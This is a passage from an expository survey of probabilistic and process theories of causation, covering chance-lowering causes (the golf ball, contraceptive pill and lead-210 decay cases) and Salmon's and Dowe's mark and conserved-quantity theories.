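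Dupré had a deeper objection to Eells's definitions, which assume that there is a complete list of relevant factors and that each combination of them has a definite tendency to produce or prevent the effect. He saw no reason to believe in such a list and called the assumption "covert determinism". Even if the list exists, 31 relevant factors would produce over two billion contexts, many of which would contain nobody. If only the contexts that contain someone counted, the birth of one baby with an unusual constitution could make it false that smoking causes lung cancer.

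Whether a complete list of factors exists depends on what the world is like, and it affects whether a cause can be insufficient for its effect. If determinism is true, the probability of cancer in a complete context is 0 or 1, with or without smoking. Smoking then raises the probability from 0 to 1 in some contexts, where it is sufficient for cancer, and makes no difference in most others. Smoking could not meet Cartwright's condition, but it would meet Skyrms's if nobody had a protective gene.

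The label "covert determinism" is unfair to Eells, because a complete context need not settle the outcome. Even in a complete context, a smoker might have a 10 per cent chance of cancer that no further fact would change. Dupré's stronger argument is that a controlled experiment can establish that smoking causes cancer without identifying a single complete context. This is a good reason not to make the truth of ordinary causal claims depend on complete contexts, but it does not show that they don't exist.

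## Can a cause lower the probability of its effect?

Cartwright dealt with causes that seem to lower the probability of their effects by holding the other relevant factors fixed. Other critics have described single events that seem to cause an outcome while making it less likely, even if one holds fixed everything that happened beforehand. If any of these cases is genuine, an event can cause another without raising its probability.

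Salmon stressed that the troublesome cases for probabilistic theories are those in which the effect is less probable with the cause than without it. An effect's low probability is not a problem in itself, because the cause may still have raised it. A smoker's 10 per cent chance of lung cancer is low, but it is higher than a non-smoker's.

### A golf ball and a contraceptive pill

Deborah Rosen devised the best-known case, which Suppes reported in his 1970 book. A golfer's approach shot hits the limb of a tree and rebounds into the hole. A spectator who knew only that the ball was going to hit a tree would think it less likely to go in, yet it goes in because it hits that limb.

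This version is the easiest to answer. Glynn (2011), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, points out that the golfer had already sliced the ball, so it was heading well wide of the hole before it reached the tree. By then it had almost no chance of going in. Hitting the limb raised that chance, and it seems to lower it only if we ignore the slice.

Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober gave a harder version in 1983. A ball is rolling towards the hole when a squirrel kicks it away. After unlikely collisions with nearby trees, it drops in anyway. Just before the kick the ball had a good chance of going in, so the kick lowered that chance even with the whole past held fixed.

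Germund Hesslow's example, from 1976, is medical. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (a blood clot), but so can pregnancy, which the pills prevent. Suppose that in some group the pill always works, and that 80 per cent of the women who do not take it become pregnant. Thrombosis affects 30 in 10,000 of those who are pregnant, 10 in 10,000 of those on the pill, and 5 in 10,000 of those who are neither. On these invented figures the rate among women who do not take the pill is

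0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 in 10,000

The contraceptive pill lowers the risk of thrombosis from 25 to 10 in 10,000, although it causes thrombosis in some of the women who take it. Cartwright's background contexts do not solve this problem, because they leave out anything the cause influences, and the pill influences whether a woman becomes pregnant.

### Cards, dice and atoms

Salmon thought that such cases are common, because many things happen "the hard way". In the dice game of craps, a player's chance of winning is slightly less than one half at the start. If the first throw is a 4, the chance falls to 1/3, because the player must now throw another 4 before a 7. If the player does so, the first 4 is a step towards the win.

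Salmon's first card game has the same feature. If the die sends the player to the deck with fewer red cards, the chance of drawing a red card falls from 10/16 to 1/4, but a player who then draws a red card has won by using that deck.

The cards in a shuffled deck lie in a definite order, so someone who knew that order could say that this player was bound to win. To rule out such hidden facts, Salmon moved the same numbers to an invented atom. Atoms can have only certain amounts of energy, which physicists number as levels, and an atom in a high level drops to lower ones until it reaches level 0. Salmon's atom starts in level 4 and drops to level 3 with probability 3/4 or to level 2 with probability 1/4. From level 3 it goes to level 1 with probability 3/4, and from level 2 with probability 1/4. Otherwise it skips level 1 and drops straight to level 0. The probability that it will at some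 time be in level 1 is

3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 10/16

Once an atom is in level 2, the probability that it will reach level 1 is only 1/4. Yet some atoms go from level 4 to level 2 to level 1, and Salmon regarded that sequence as a causal chain. He added that the energy levels of real atoms provide similar cases.

### The decay of lead-210

Dowe's *The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Chance Raising* (1999) uses a real example, the decay of lead-210. Almost every lead-210 nucleus decays into bismuth-210, and almost every bismuth-210 nucleus then decays into polonium-210. On Dowe's figures, about 18 lead-210 nuclei in a billion decay instead into mercury-206, which always decays into thallium-206, and about 500 bismuth-210 nuclei in a billion decay directly into thallium-206.

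Let C be the decay of the lead to bismuth, D its decay to mercury, and E the production of thallium. One of C and D must happen eventually, so

P(E) = P(C) × P(E|C) + P(D) × P(E|D)

P(E) = (1 − 1.8 × 10⁻⁸) × 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ + 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ × 1 = 5.18 × 10⁻⁷

The decay to bismuth lowers the probability of thallium, since P(E|C) is only 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ while P(E|not-C) is 1. A lead nucleus that never becomes bismuth becomes mercury, which is then certain to become thallium.

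Dowe's figures come from a textbook of 1966. Current nuclear data give a higher rate for the decay of bismuth to thallium, but the result is the same:

| | Figures from 1966 | Current figures |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-210 becomes mercury-206 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Bismuth-210 becomes thallium-206 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.32 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability of thallium at the start | 5.18 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.34 × 10⁻⁶ |
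| Probability of thallium after decay to bismuth | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.32 × 10⁻⁶ |

Revised data are unlikely to change which probability is higher. If d is the probability of the mercury route and p the probability that bismuth yields thallium, the overall probability of thallium is (1 − d)p + d, or p + d(1 − p). This is greater than p as long as the mercury route is possible and bismuth does not always yield thallium.

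By current figures, about 98.6 per cent of the thallium that lead-210 produces comes through bismuth. Dowe concludes that when a nucleus goes from lead to bismuth to thallium, the decay to bismuth causes the thallium, even though it made thallium less likely.

### Describing the event in more detail

Rosen's *In Defense of a Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1978) defends Suppes by treating both the golf ball and the pill as incompletely described cases. Hitting a tree makes the ball less likely to go in, but hitting that limb at that angle and with that force makes it very likely. Similarly, the pill may raise a particular woman's risk of thrombosis because of her body, even if it lowers the average risk.

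In 1984 Suppes accepted this answer for the golf ball, but added that nobody could have given the detailed description until the ball had gone in. Neither probabilities nor the laws of mechanics would have helped anyone predict the shot. The answer also extends to the squirrel, since a full description of the kick and the positions of the trees might make the outcome likely, and to the cards, if the description includes their order in the deck.

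Salmon accepted that this approach succeeds in many cases but saw no reason to expect that it always would. Glynn compares Rosen's confidence to the belief that every event has a sufficient cause that people would find if they looked closely enough. He also objects that people who blame the pill for a patient's thrombosis rely on knowing that pills can cause clots, that she took them, and that she did not become pregnant, not on unknown details of her body.

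The approach fails for Salmon's atom and for lead-210 if quantum mechanics, as physicists usually present it, is complete. In that case, no difference between two bismuth-210 nuclei makes one more likely to become thallium. Rosen's defence would need a factor missing from quantum mechanics, of the kind Born asked about in 1926.

### Saying that the effect came despite the event

Another reply is to deny that these events are causes. On this view the ball went into the hole despite the squirrel's kick. Suppes gave this reply to Salmon's atom example, denying that the sequence from level 4 to level 2 to level 1 is causal. He suggested making the probabilities more extreme, so that an atom almost always reaches level 1 but hardly ever does so from level 2. If an atom did reach level 1 from level 2, people would be inclined to say that it did so in spite of having been in level 2.

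Sober and Papineau disagree about the squirrel's kick in *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*. Sober thinks the kick plainly caused the ball to drop in, and infers that causes need not raise the probability of their effects. Papineau answers that the kick "scarcely helped the ball get into the cup" and that the ball went in by luck. But he also thinks the probabilistic theory itself gives strong reasons to admit causes that lower the chances of their effects, and he counts this against the theory.

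In *The Facts of Causation* (1995), D. H. Mellor claimed that a cause is evidence for its effect, explains it, and is a means of bringing it about. He argued that each of these requires the cause to raise the chance of its effect. If a spark made an explosion less likely, for example, the spark would be evidence against the explosion.

Beebee (1998), in *Do causes raise the chances of effects?*, rejects all three arguments. Something can be evidence for an event without raising its chance, as effects are for their causes. In Salmon's early account of explanation, factors that lower an event's probability can help explain it. Beebee also imagines a climber who gets down safely from a dangerous summit by a route that gave her a worse chance than any other she might have taken. That route was still her means of getting down.

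Beebee also notes that an event can raise the chance of an effect without causing it. Suppose one person poisons a man's soup and another poisons his coffee. He tosses a coin to choose between them, drinks the coffee and dies. Poisoning the soup raised his chance of dying but did not kill him, because he never ate it.

Beebee distinguishes three opinions about the squirrel: that the kick caused the ball to go in, that the ball went in despite the kick, and that both are true. She concludes that common sense cannot decide between them. This weakens the squirrel as a counterexample, because anyone who thinks that causes must raise chances can consistently deny that the kick was a cause. Denying causation is more awkward in the case of lead-210. When a bismuth nucleus emits an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons), what remains is a thallium nucleus, and it is odd to say that the thallium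 formed despite the bismuth.

### Following the probability over time

Eells, who agrees with Papineau about the squirrel, developed a systematic version of the "despite" reply in his 1991 book. He tracked how the probability of an effect changes between an earlier event and the effect itself. As Dowe summarises the theory, C causes E if the probability of E rises at the time of C and stays high until E occurs. If the probability falls at C and E occurs anyway, E happens despite C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further category, which Eells called autonomous, for cases in which the probability rises at C but falls back to its old value or below before E occurs.

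The squirrel case fits Eells's theory. The ball's chance of going in drops at the kick and rises when it rebounds towards the hole, so the ball goes in despite the kick and because of the rebound. For lead-210, the probability of thallium is 5.18 × 10⁻⁷ until the lead decays to bismuth, when it falls to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ and stays there until the thallium appears. So the theory implies that this decay did not cause the thallium, which Dowe regards as plainly wrong.

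Part of the difficulty would remain even without the mercury route. If lead-210 always became bismuth, the probability of thallium would be 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ both before and after the lead decayed, although every thallium nucleus would depend on that decay. An event that is bound to happen eventually cannot raise the probability of its effect, as long as it does not matter when the effect occurs.

### Chains of dependence

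David Lewis and Peter Menzies allowed a cause to lower the overall chance of its effect. In Lewis's theory, one event depends on another if the first would have had a much lower chance without the second. An effect need not depend directly on its cause, as long as a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. Menzies required such a chain for any choice of intermediate times. Good's interpolated links are an earlier version of the same idea.

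Chains work well for the squirrel case, because the ball's position after each collision depends on the collision before. It is less clear that they work for the pill. A chain would need some change in the woman's body that the pill makes more likely and that makes thrombosis more likely. Glynn notes that contraceptive pills work by imitating the hormonal effects of pregnancy, so pregnancy might well have produced the same change.

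Dowe accepts that Lewis and Menzies can deal with lead-210 as it actually decays. The intermediate event is the existence of the bismuth nucleus at some time between the two decays. If the lead had not decayed to bismuth, that nucleus would almost certainly not have existed. If the nucleus had vanished at that time, there would have been almost no chance of thallium, because the lead had already decayed and could no longer become mercury. Each event depends on the one before, so there is a complete chain from the lead's decay to the thallium.

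The same reasoning seems to apply to Salmon's atom, which normally stays in a level for some time before it drops again. The atom's presence in level 2 a moment after it arrives there can serve as the middle event, as the bismuth nucleus does. Salmon, however, thought that nothing could fill the gap between the atom's levels, and Glynn agrees that chains fail there.

Dowe therefore alters the example, following a suggestion by Salmon. Suppose that time consists of separate instants and that the bismuth becomes thallium at the very next instant after it forms. No event can then occur between the two to form a chain. Nor does the thallium depend directly on the decay to bismuth, since that decay lowered the chance of thallium. On Lewis's and Menzies's theories, then, the decay did not cause the thallium.

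Real bismuth-210 has a half-life of about five days, and nobody knows whether time consists of separate instants, so a defender could dismiss the case as fanciful. But Dowe's point is that the number of events between a cause and its effect should not matter. If the decay to bismuth causes the thallium when five days separate them, it is hard to see why it should not when nothing separates them.

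Treating every chain of causes as causation also counts too many events as causes. Glynn discusses an example of Michael McDermott's, in which a dog bites off a man's right forefinger. The next day the man detonates a bomb with his left forefinger, but without the bite he would have used his right. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and pressing the button with his left hand caused the explosion. A chain therefore connects the bite to the explosion, but few people would say that the bite caused it.

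### Holding the other route fixed

Glynn's own solution starts from the observation that these events act on their effects by more than one route. The pill promotes thrombosis through the blood and prevents it by preventing pregnancy. To find out whether the pill caused a particular woman's thrombosis, Glynn holds fixed what actually happened on the pregnancy route, which is that she did not become pregnant. On the figures above, the pill raises the risk from 5 to 10 in 10,000 among women who are not pregnant.

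He gives another example in which Suzy and Billy want to cross a rickety bridge. Billy, who is heavier, will certainly cross if Suzy does not. If she does, he will toss a coin to decide whether to follow. The bridge collapses with probability 0.3 if only Suzy crosses, 0.8 if only Billy does and 0.9 if both do. Suzy's crossing therefore lowers the probability of a collapse from 0.8 to 0.6, the average of 0.3 and 0.9. Suppose that she crosses, Billy follows, and the bridge collapses. Given that Billy was on the bridge, her crossing raised the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, so Glynn counts it as a cause.

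We cannot hold just any fact fixed. Suppose a water main bursts, a nearby levee holds, and the neighbourhood floods. Only a burst main or a failed levee could have caused the flood, so given the flood, the burst main makes it more likely that the levee held. But the burst did not cause the levee to hold. Glynn therefore excludes anything that happens after the supposed effect.

Glynn also restricts his analysis to "reasonably natural" events, but he does not define "natural". Without this restriction, every event would seem to raise the probability of every other. For any C and E, one can define an event that occurs if C does not happen or E does, and given that event, C makes E certain. His analysis still defines causation by probabilities and time order, but applying it requires a prior way to tell natural events from contrived ones.

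Salmon's atom needs a small change before Glynn's method applies. In the original, every atom that skips level 3 goes through level 2, so holding fixed that the atom skipped level 3 leaves no case without level 2 for comparison. Glynn adds a 0.2 chance that the atom drops from level 4 straight to level 0, and gives levels 2 and 3 a chance of 0.4 each. Passing through level 2 still lowers the probability of reaching level 1, from 0.5 to 0.25. But given that the atom skipped level 3, it raises that probability from 0 to 0.25.

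Lead-210 presents the same obstacle if the nucleus has to become either bismuth or mercury. Dowe sets the case up this way by giving his events no dates and assuming that the nuclei decay quickly compared with the period in question. But real lead-210 has a half-life of about 22 years, so at any given time a nucleus may not have decayed. Given that it has not become mercury, the alternative to bismuth is that it is still lead and has not produced thallium, so Glynn's method counts the decay to bismuth as a cause.

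Giving the effect a date makes an even larger difference. On current figures, a nucleus that is bismuth today has a chance of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ of becoming thallium within 30 days, compared with about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ for one that is still lead. The decay to bismuth makes thallium within 30 days about 500 times more likely, but thallium eventually 1.4 per cent less likely. A defender who takes singular causes to have dated effects can reply that Dowe's decay raises the probability after all.

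This reply risks turning anything that affects an event's timing into a cause of that event. Treatment that keeps a dying patient alive until next year raises the probability of death next year, but it would be strange to call it a cause of death. The reply also fails for Dowe's imaginary cascade if the lead was about to decay one way or the other, because the mercury route would then have produced thallium almost as soon.

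Glynn accepts an odd consequence of his theory. A boulder falls and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Given that the boulder was a metre from the hiker's head, its earlier fall raised his chance of surviving, because it gave him time to see the boulder coming. So on Glynn's theory, the fall caused the hiker's survival. Glynn thinks this is true but misleading, because the fall protected the hiker only from a danger that it had created.

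### Compared with what?

Hitchcock, in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, thinks that the dispute arises because people leave out what they are comparing the cause with. A golfer who slices the ball into the hole might instead have hit it straight, or not swung at all. The slice made the ball less likely to go in than a straight shot would have, but more likely than no shot. In Hitchcock's view, none of these alternatives is the correct one to compare with. Relative to not swinging, the slice caused the ball to go in, but relative to a straight shot, the ball went in despite the slice.

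He supports this by noting that stressing a different word can change whether a causal claim is true. Suppose that Susan stole a bicycle and the police arrested her. Her *stealing* the bicycle caused her arrest, since she would not have been arrested for buying it. But if she would have been arrested for stealing something else, it is false that her stealing the *bicycle* caused the arrest.

This treatment covers every case so far without requiring a search for hidden details or intermediate events. Being in level 2 is a cause of reaching level 1 relative to staying in level 4, but not relative to being in level 3. The decay to bismuth is a cause of the thallium relative to remaining lead, but not relative to becoming mercury. The treatment also explains why people disagree about the squirrel, and why some want to give both answers.

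But almost any event raises the probability of an outcome relative to some worse alternative. On Hitchcock's theory, the squirrel's kick caused the ball to go in, relative to the squirrel's running off with it. The theory therefore gives no plain answer to whether the kick was a cause. Someone who wants to know what actually happened to the ball may feel that a comparison with alternatives doesn't address their question.

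Hitchcock regards causes that lower probabilities as a solved problem, and worries more about events that raise the probability of an outcome without causing it. Suppose two gunmen shoot at a Ming vase, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of hitting it, and only one hits. The man who missed raised the chance that the vase would shatter from 0.5 to 0.75, but he did not shatter it. Glynn can exclude his shot as a cause because, given that it missed, it made no difference to the vase. Hitchcock observes that it is natural to appeal instead to the bullet that travelled from the other man's gun to the vase. But sound and light also reached the vase from the gun of the man who missed, so this appeal works only if there is some way to say which connecting processes count.

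## Can physical processes replace probability-raising?

Anyone who says the bullet broke Hitchcock's vase, on the grounds that a process connected the two, has to explain what a physical connection is and which connections matter. Salmon thought that Reichenbach, Good and Suppes all went wrong by trying to build causal relations out of probability relations between separate events, ignoring the physical connections between those events.

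Good's remedy for a broken chain was to add more events in between, but the same question then arises about each neighbouring pair. Salmon instead took continuous processes, such as the flight of a ball, as basic and treated most events as places where processes meet. When a golf ball hits a tree limb and drops into the hole, the collision is a cause, however unlikely the shot was, because the ball itself travels from the tree to the hole. If this is right, a cause need not be sufficient for its effect, or even make it more likely.

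### Beams of light and moving spots

Salmon needed to distinguish genuine processes from things that only look like them. In his favourite example, a spotlight rotates at the centre of a circular building. Light travels from the lamp to the wall, and a bright spot travels round the wall, both along continuous paths. A red filter placed in the beam turns the light red from there to the wall, but a red filter placed against the wall turns the spot red only there, and the spot is white again as soon as it moves on.

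Salmon called a local change of this kind a mark. In his 1984 book, *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, he counted a process as causal if it can carry a mark onwards without further intervention. The beam can do this, even if nobody ever marks it, but the spot can't, so Salmon called the spot a pseudo-process.

The idea comes from Reichenbach, who used marks in 1928 to make sense of special relativity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* explains. A spot of light can travel faster than light, although nothing is supposed to. If a lamp turned once a second, its spot on a wall 48,000 kilometres away would move at more than 300,000 kilometres per second, which is faster than light. This breaks no law, because the spot carries nothing from one part of the wall to the next.

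Salmon also had to say what carrying a mark is without appealing to the kind of hidden power that Hume had sought and failed to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he borrowed Bertrand Russell's account of motion, on which moving from one place to another is only being at the places in between at the times in between. Likewise, a process transmits a mark between two points if the mark is present at every point between them without further intervention.

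The mark test excludes the moving spot but not the noise of the shot that missed the vase. A silencer would change the sound all the way to the vase, so the sound is also a causal process.

### Interactive forks

Salmon counted a meeting of two processes as a causal interaction only if both processes change and both changes last. When two pool balls collide, each leaves with a new motion and keeps it. Two beams of light can cross and continue unchanged, and a car's shadow bends as it passes over a signpost but then regains its shape, so neither is a causal interaction.

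Salmon at first hoped to describe interactions by a pattern of probabilities. Suppose a novice at pool has an even chance of sinking the 8-ball. The balls lie so that the cue ball will drop into another pocket shortly afterwards if the 8-ball goes in, and almost certainly won't if it doesn't. Given the shot, the probability that the cue ball drops is 1/2. Given the shot and the fall of the 8-ball, it is 1. Both balls therefore drop with probability 1/2, whereas two independent events with these chances would both occur with probability 1/4.

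Unlike the common cause in a conjunctive fork, the shot leaves its two effects correlated. Salmon called this pattern an interactive fork:

P(A and B|C) > P(A|C) × P(B|C)

The example is awkward for Suppes because the 8-ball's fall comes first and raises the probability of the cue ball's fall, and the shot does not screen off one fall from the other. Suppes therefore needs some other event to show that the 8-ball's fall is a spurious cause. The motions of the two balls just after they collide would do this, but Salmon thought it a weakness to need such an artificial event. He held instead that the 8-ball's fall does not cause the cue ball's fall because no process runs from one falling ball to the other.

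Reichenbach's usual answer, to describe the cause more fully, also works here, because the cue ball's exact speed and direction determine where both balls go. Salmon's example of Compton scattering is harder to dismiss. A photon (a particle of light) strikes an electron and gives it some of its energy. Suppose the electron has a 1 in 10 chance of receiving about a fifth of the energy. The photon then has the same chance of keeping about four-fifths, since the total stays constant. The two outcomes occur together with probability 1/10, not the 1/100 they would have if they were independent. As physicists usually present quantum mechanics, no fuller description of the particles before they collide determines how the energy will divide.

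Even so, probabilities can't define an interaction. An expert who never missed the novice's shot would sink both balls with probability 1. The joint probability would then equal the product of the separate probabilities, 1 × 1, so the inequality would fail although the balls collide just as before. By 1984 Salmon himself thought it inadvisable to characterise these concepts statistically.

### Why marks depended on counterfactuals

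Cartwright found a case in which the moving spot seems to pass the mark test. A moment before someone holds a red filter against the wall, someone else fits a red lens to the lamp. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red. Salmon (1994) recalls in *Causality without Counterfactuals* that this case forced him to require that the spot would have stayed white if nobody had marked it. Cartwright's spot fails this condition because the lens would have turned it red anyway.

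The added condition is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances. Salmon's 1984 definition of an interaction also used counterfactuals, since it required that each process would have kept its old character if the two had not met. Philip Kitcher objected that "the counterfactuals are the heart of the theory", and that the theory could in principle do without the processes and interactions. The objection was serious because Salmon wanted causation to be an objective feature of the world and thought that the truth of a counterfactual depends on context.

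The amended test still gives wrong answers. It excludes sound, because it requires a process to be capable of continuing unchanged without interactions, and sound consists of continual interactions in the air. It also counts some shadows as causal processes. Salmon imagines a truck that casts a shadow on the roadside and hits an overhanging branch, which dents the truck's roof. The shadow changes shape at the branch and keeps its new shape, and it would have kept the old one if the truck had missed the branch, so it passes the test.

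### Conserved quantities

Dowe proposed a replacement in *Wesley Salmon’s Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory* (1992). It relies on quantities whose total physical law keeps constant, such as momentum, electric charge and energy (counting mass as a form of energy). Two definitions make up the theory:

- A causal process is the world line (the path through space and time) of any object that has a conserved quantity.
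- A causal interaction occurs where world lines cross and the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

The moving spot has a size, a shape and a speed, but no energy or momentum of its own, since the energy belongs to the wall. The truck's shadow fails for the same reason. Neither definition mentions what would have happened in other circumstances, because whether a ball has momentum depends on its actual state.

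Dowe's theory also covers cases that Salmon had struggled with, in which one process splits into two or two merge into one. When a lead-210 nucleus decays into bismuth, its charge rises from 82 to 83 and it emits an electron with a charge of −1. The total charge is still 82, and the decay counts as an interaction. The definition doesn't require the decay to be inevitable or to make anything else likely.

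Anton Froeyman doubts that these theories are as new as they appear. In *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, he argues that the mark theory reduces to a counterfactual theory, and Dowe's theory to David Fair's 1979 account of causation as the transmission of energy.

### Where Salmon and Dowe still differed

In 1994 Salmon accepted Dowe's definition of an interaction. He stopped using marks in his definitions but kept them as an experimental method for tracing processes, as with radioactive tracers. He also changed Dowe's definition of a process, at first by replacing conserved quantities with invariant ones, which are the same for every observer. A moving train has momentum for someone on the ground but none for a passenger, whereas an electron has the same charge for everyone. Salmon reasoned that observers agree about which events are causally connected, so the definition should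 use only quantities they agree about. In 1997 he returned to conserved quantities, because his answer to one of Hitchcock's counterexamples depended on conservation.

The lasting disagreement was about whether it is enough for an object to possess the quantity. Salmon required the process to transmit it, meaning that a fixed amount is present at every stage between two points, with no interaction along the way that exchanges that quantity. He had the wall example in mind. The part of the wall under the moving spot always contains energy, so if this changing patch counts as an object, it possesses energy throughout. But the patch does not transmit energy, because the lamp keeps supplying more.

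Dowe answered that the patch is not an object. He compared it to a supposed thing that is first a coin in his pocket, then a red pen on his desk, then his watch. Such a thing has mass at every moment, but it isn't one thing that persists. Dowe therefore relied on the identity of objects over time, which he left undefined. Salmon thought this was a poor substitute for his own definition. Identity over time can be unclear when a body replaces its cells or a boat its planks, and when two identical particles collide, quantum mechanics does not settle which outgoing particle is which incoming one.

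Dowe in turn objected that real processes are hardly ever free of interactions. A baseball, for example, hits air molecules all the way to a window. Salmon replied that the flight is strictly a long series of short processes, which people may treat as one when the exchanges are too small to matter. He considered this difference mainly one of terminology.

Hitchcock's counterexample is a harder test of Salmon's definition. A shadow crosses a metal plate with electric charge spread evenly over it, so the shaded area always contains the same amount of charge, and no lamp has to supply it. Salmon replied that conserved quantities add up where processes cross. If the shadow carried charge, the charge at each place would rise when the shadow arrived and fall when it left, but the charge stays constant. This is a good answer, but Salmon's definition still begins with the path of "an object", so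 he still has to say what an object is.

### Which connections matter

Conserved quantities help identify what broke the vase. Salmon discusses a baseball and a nitrogen molecule that strike a window at almost the same time. A hard-hit baseball has a momentum of about 6 kilogram-metres per second, and a nitrogen molecule about 2 × 10⁻²³. The pieces of glass fly off with far more momentum than the molecule could have given them, so the baseball broke the window. The same reasoning favours the bullet over the noise of the other gun.

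Tracing physical processes doesn't always identify which properties explain an outcome. Hitchcock pointed out that a cue tipped with blue chalk gives a billiard ball both momentum and a blue spot. The ball carries both across the table, and the network of processes alone does not show that only the momentum explains where the ball goes. Salmon compared such a network to a map of telephone lines, which shows who is connected to whom but not what they say.

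Salmon responded by bringing probability back. In 1997 he wrote that neither probability relations nor connecting processes explain anything without the other. He had spent years on the need for processes and admitted that he had neglected the need for probability relations.

Salmon also relied on Reichenbach for the direction of causation. An exchange of momentum is still an exchange if time is reversed, so the definitions do not determine which event is the cause. He and Dowe both used forks open to the future to supply the direction, so the doubts about whether the world contains enough such forks also apply to their accounts.

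### Connected events that are not cause and effect

Dowe called events "misconnections" when a causal process links them but neither causes the other. In a well-known case from Cartwright, someone sprays a healthy plant with a weedkiller that kills nine plants in ten, and the plant survives. A continuous process runs from the spraying to the plant's later health, but few people would say that the weedkiller caused the plant to survive. Papineau gives the example of a fat child who becomes a thin adult.

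Dowe argues that misconnections are everywhere. When a tennis ball hits a brick wall, the same processes lead to the ball rebounding, the wall remaining standing and the ball remaining green, but of these the collision causes only the rebound.

Probability-raising and the conserved-quantity theory each handle the other's counterexamples. Probability-raising correctly excludes the weedkiller, which made survival less likely, and the ball, which did not make the wall more likely to stand. But it wrongly excludes the squirrel's kick and the decay of lead to bismuth, which the conserved-quantity theory includes.

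Dowe first tried to improve the process theory itself by requiring an unbroken thread of conserved quantities from cause to effect. The thread can pass from one object or quantity to another only at an interaction in which both change under a single law. No such thread connects the ball's momentum to its colour. The requirement may also rule out the weedkiller as a cause of the plant's survival, if the poisoned cells die and the plant lives on through cells that the poison never reached.

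A numerical example shows that this repair fails. Suppose an object has 50 units of some conserved quantity and breaks down if it has fewer than 45. One interaction adds 20 units, and a later one removes 30, which leaves 40. Because the object and the quantity stay the same, a thread connects the gain of 20 to the object's being below 45. But the gain did not cause the breakdown, since without it the object would have ended with only 20 units. Similarly, heating a cold room for an hour does not cause it to be unbearably cold after someone else opens the window.

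### The chance along one path

Dowe could not combine the two theories just by requiring both a process and an increase in probability, because the decay of lead to bismuth would fail the second requirement. Like Glynn, he separates the paths by which an event affects an outcome. The decay to bismuth opened one route to thallium and closed the more reliable route through mercury.

Dowe therefore divides an effect's chance into components, one for each path. He compares this with the gravitational force on the moon, which has one component due to the earth and another due to the sun. In his combined account, C causes E if and only if two conditions hold:

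1. A causal thread runs from C to E.
2. If the path actually taken had been the only one, C would have raised the chance of E.

The nucleus actually took the path through bismuth, along which the chance of thallium is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. If that were the only path, a nucleus that did not decay to bismuth would have no chance of becoming thallium. Since 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ is greater than 0, the decay to bismuth caused the thallium. Because the account needs no event between the two decays, it gives the same answer if the bismuth decays at the next instant, a case in which Lewis's and Menzies's chains fail.

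The comparison reverses along the mercury path, where the chance of thallium is 0 if the lead becomes bismuth and 1 if it does not. The decay to bismuth therefore tended to prevent the thallium by one path while causing it by another.

The lead nucleus has a mercury route because of the laws of nature, so Dowe's condition depends on what would happen if those laws were different. This is a drawback, because the process theory was meant to avoid counterfactuals, and this one is more remote than any that Salmon used.

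Dowe did not adopt the combined account. He set it out to show what people who want to unite processes and probabilities could achieve on their own assumptions. He thought that causes may well always raise the chances of their effects, but that causation should explain chance, not the other way round.

### Does the combined account let in every process?

Beebee (2004) argues in *Chance-Changing Causal Processes* that an event can lower the chance of an outcome only if the outcome could also have come about in some other way. Without that alternative, the outcome would have no chance unless the event occurred, so the event would raise its chance. This reasoning applies to any chance-lowering event that a process connects to the outcome.

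The weedkiller case shows the difficulty. An unsprayed plant would probably have survived through its normal growth. Beebee removes that possibility by supposing that an unsprayed plant would catch a fatal disease through its leaves, in which case spraying raises the chance of survival. The 0.95 in the table is invented, and the figures for lead rest on Dowe's assumption that the nucleus must become either bismuth or mercury.

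| | Chance with the event | Chance without it | Chance without it, other route removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay to bismuth, then thallium | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 0 |
| Weedkiller, then survival | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0 |

The two rows have the same pattern, so if the decay is a cause, the weedkiller seems to be one too. Dowe could reply that the plant survives by the same biological processes whether or not anyone sprays it, so there is no separate route to remove. But the routes through bismuth and mercury also begin with the same nucleus. To distinguish the cases, he would need a rule for when two routes count as different, which the combined account does not supply.

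Beebee proposes two causal relations instead of one. When a process connects C to E, C causes E if C raises the chance of E, and C hinders E if C lowers it. The weedkiller hindered the plant's survival, the squirrel's kick hindered the ball's fall into the hole, and the decay to bismuth hindered the production of thallium, even though all three outcomes occurred.

She has an explanation for why philosophers overlooked hindering. Under determinism, an event that lowers the chance of an outcome must lower it from 1 to 0, and then the outcome does not occur. So an outcome can be hindered and still occur only if the world is indeterministic.

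This treatment is consistent, and it keeps the principle that causes raise the chances of their effects. It improves on the reply that the thallium formed despite the bismuth, because it accepts that the decay is causally connected to the thallium. But it still requires us to give up the judgement that the decay caused the thallium. Whether that is a real loss depends on how much the word "cause" adds once everyone agrees on the process and the chances.

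### Exact amounts as effects

In *Physical Causation*, Dowe tried to exclude misconnections from his own theory by restricting what can be an effect. An effect must be the possession of a definite amount of a conserved quantity, or a change in that amount. "The object has 40 units" qualifies, but "the object has fewer than 45 units" does not, because many different amounts would make it true. On this view, the gain of 20 units did not cause the object to be below 45.

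Hausman (2002), in *Physical causation*, thought this solution was worse than the problem. Survival is consistent with countless exact physical states, so it cannot be an effect either. This means that although the weedkiller no longer causes the plant to survive, watering the plant does not cause it to survive either. Nor does the squirrel's kick cause the ball to fall into the hole, since the ball could fall in at many speeds. Dowe also allowed everyday facts to count as effects if they depend on exact physical ones. But being below 45 depends on having exactly 40, so Hausman suspected a contradiction.

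Hausman recommended that Dowe accept that hitting the ball is causally connected to the wall's still standing, and explain separately why nobody would call the hit a cause. Dowe moved in a similar direction in *Causation and Misconnections* (2004), which defends the process theory as giving a sufficient condition for causation and denies that intuitions about misconnections are sacrosanct.

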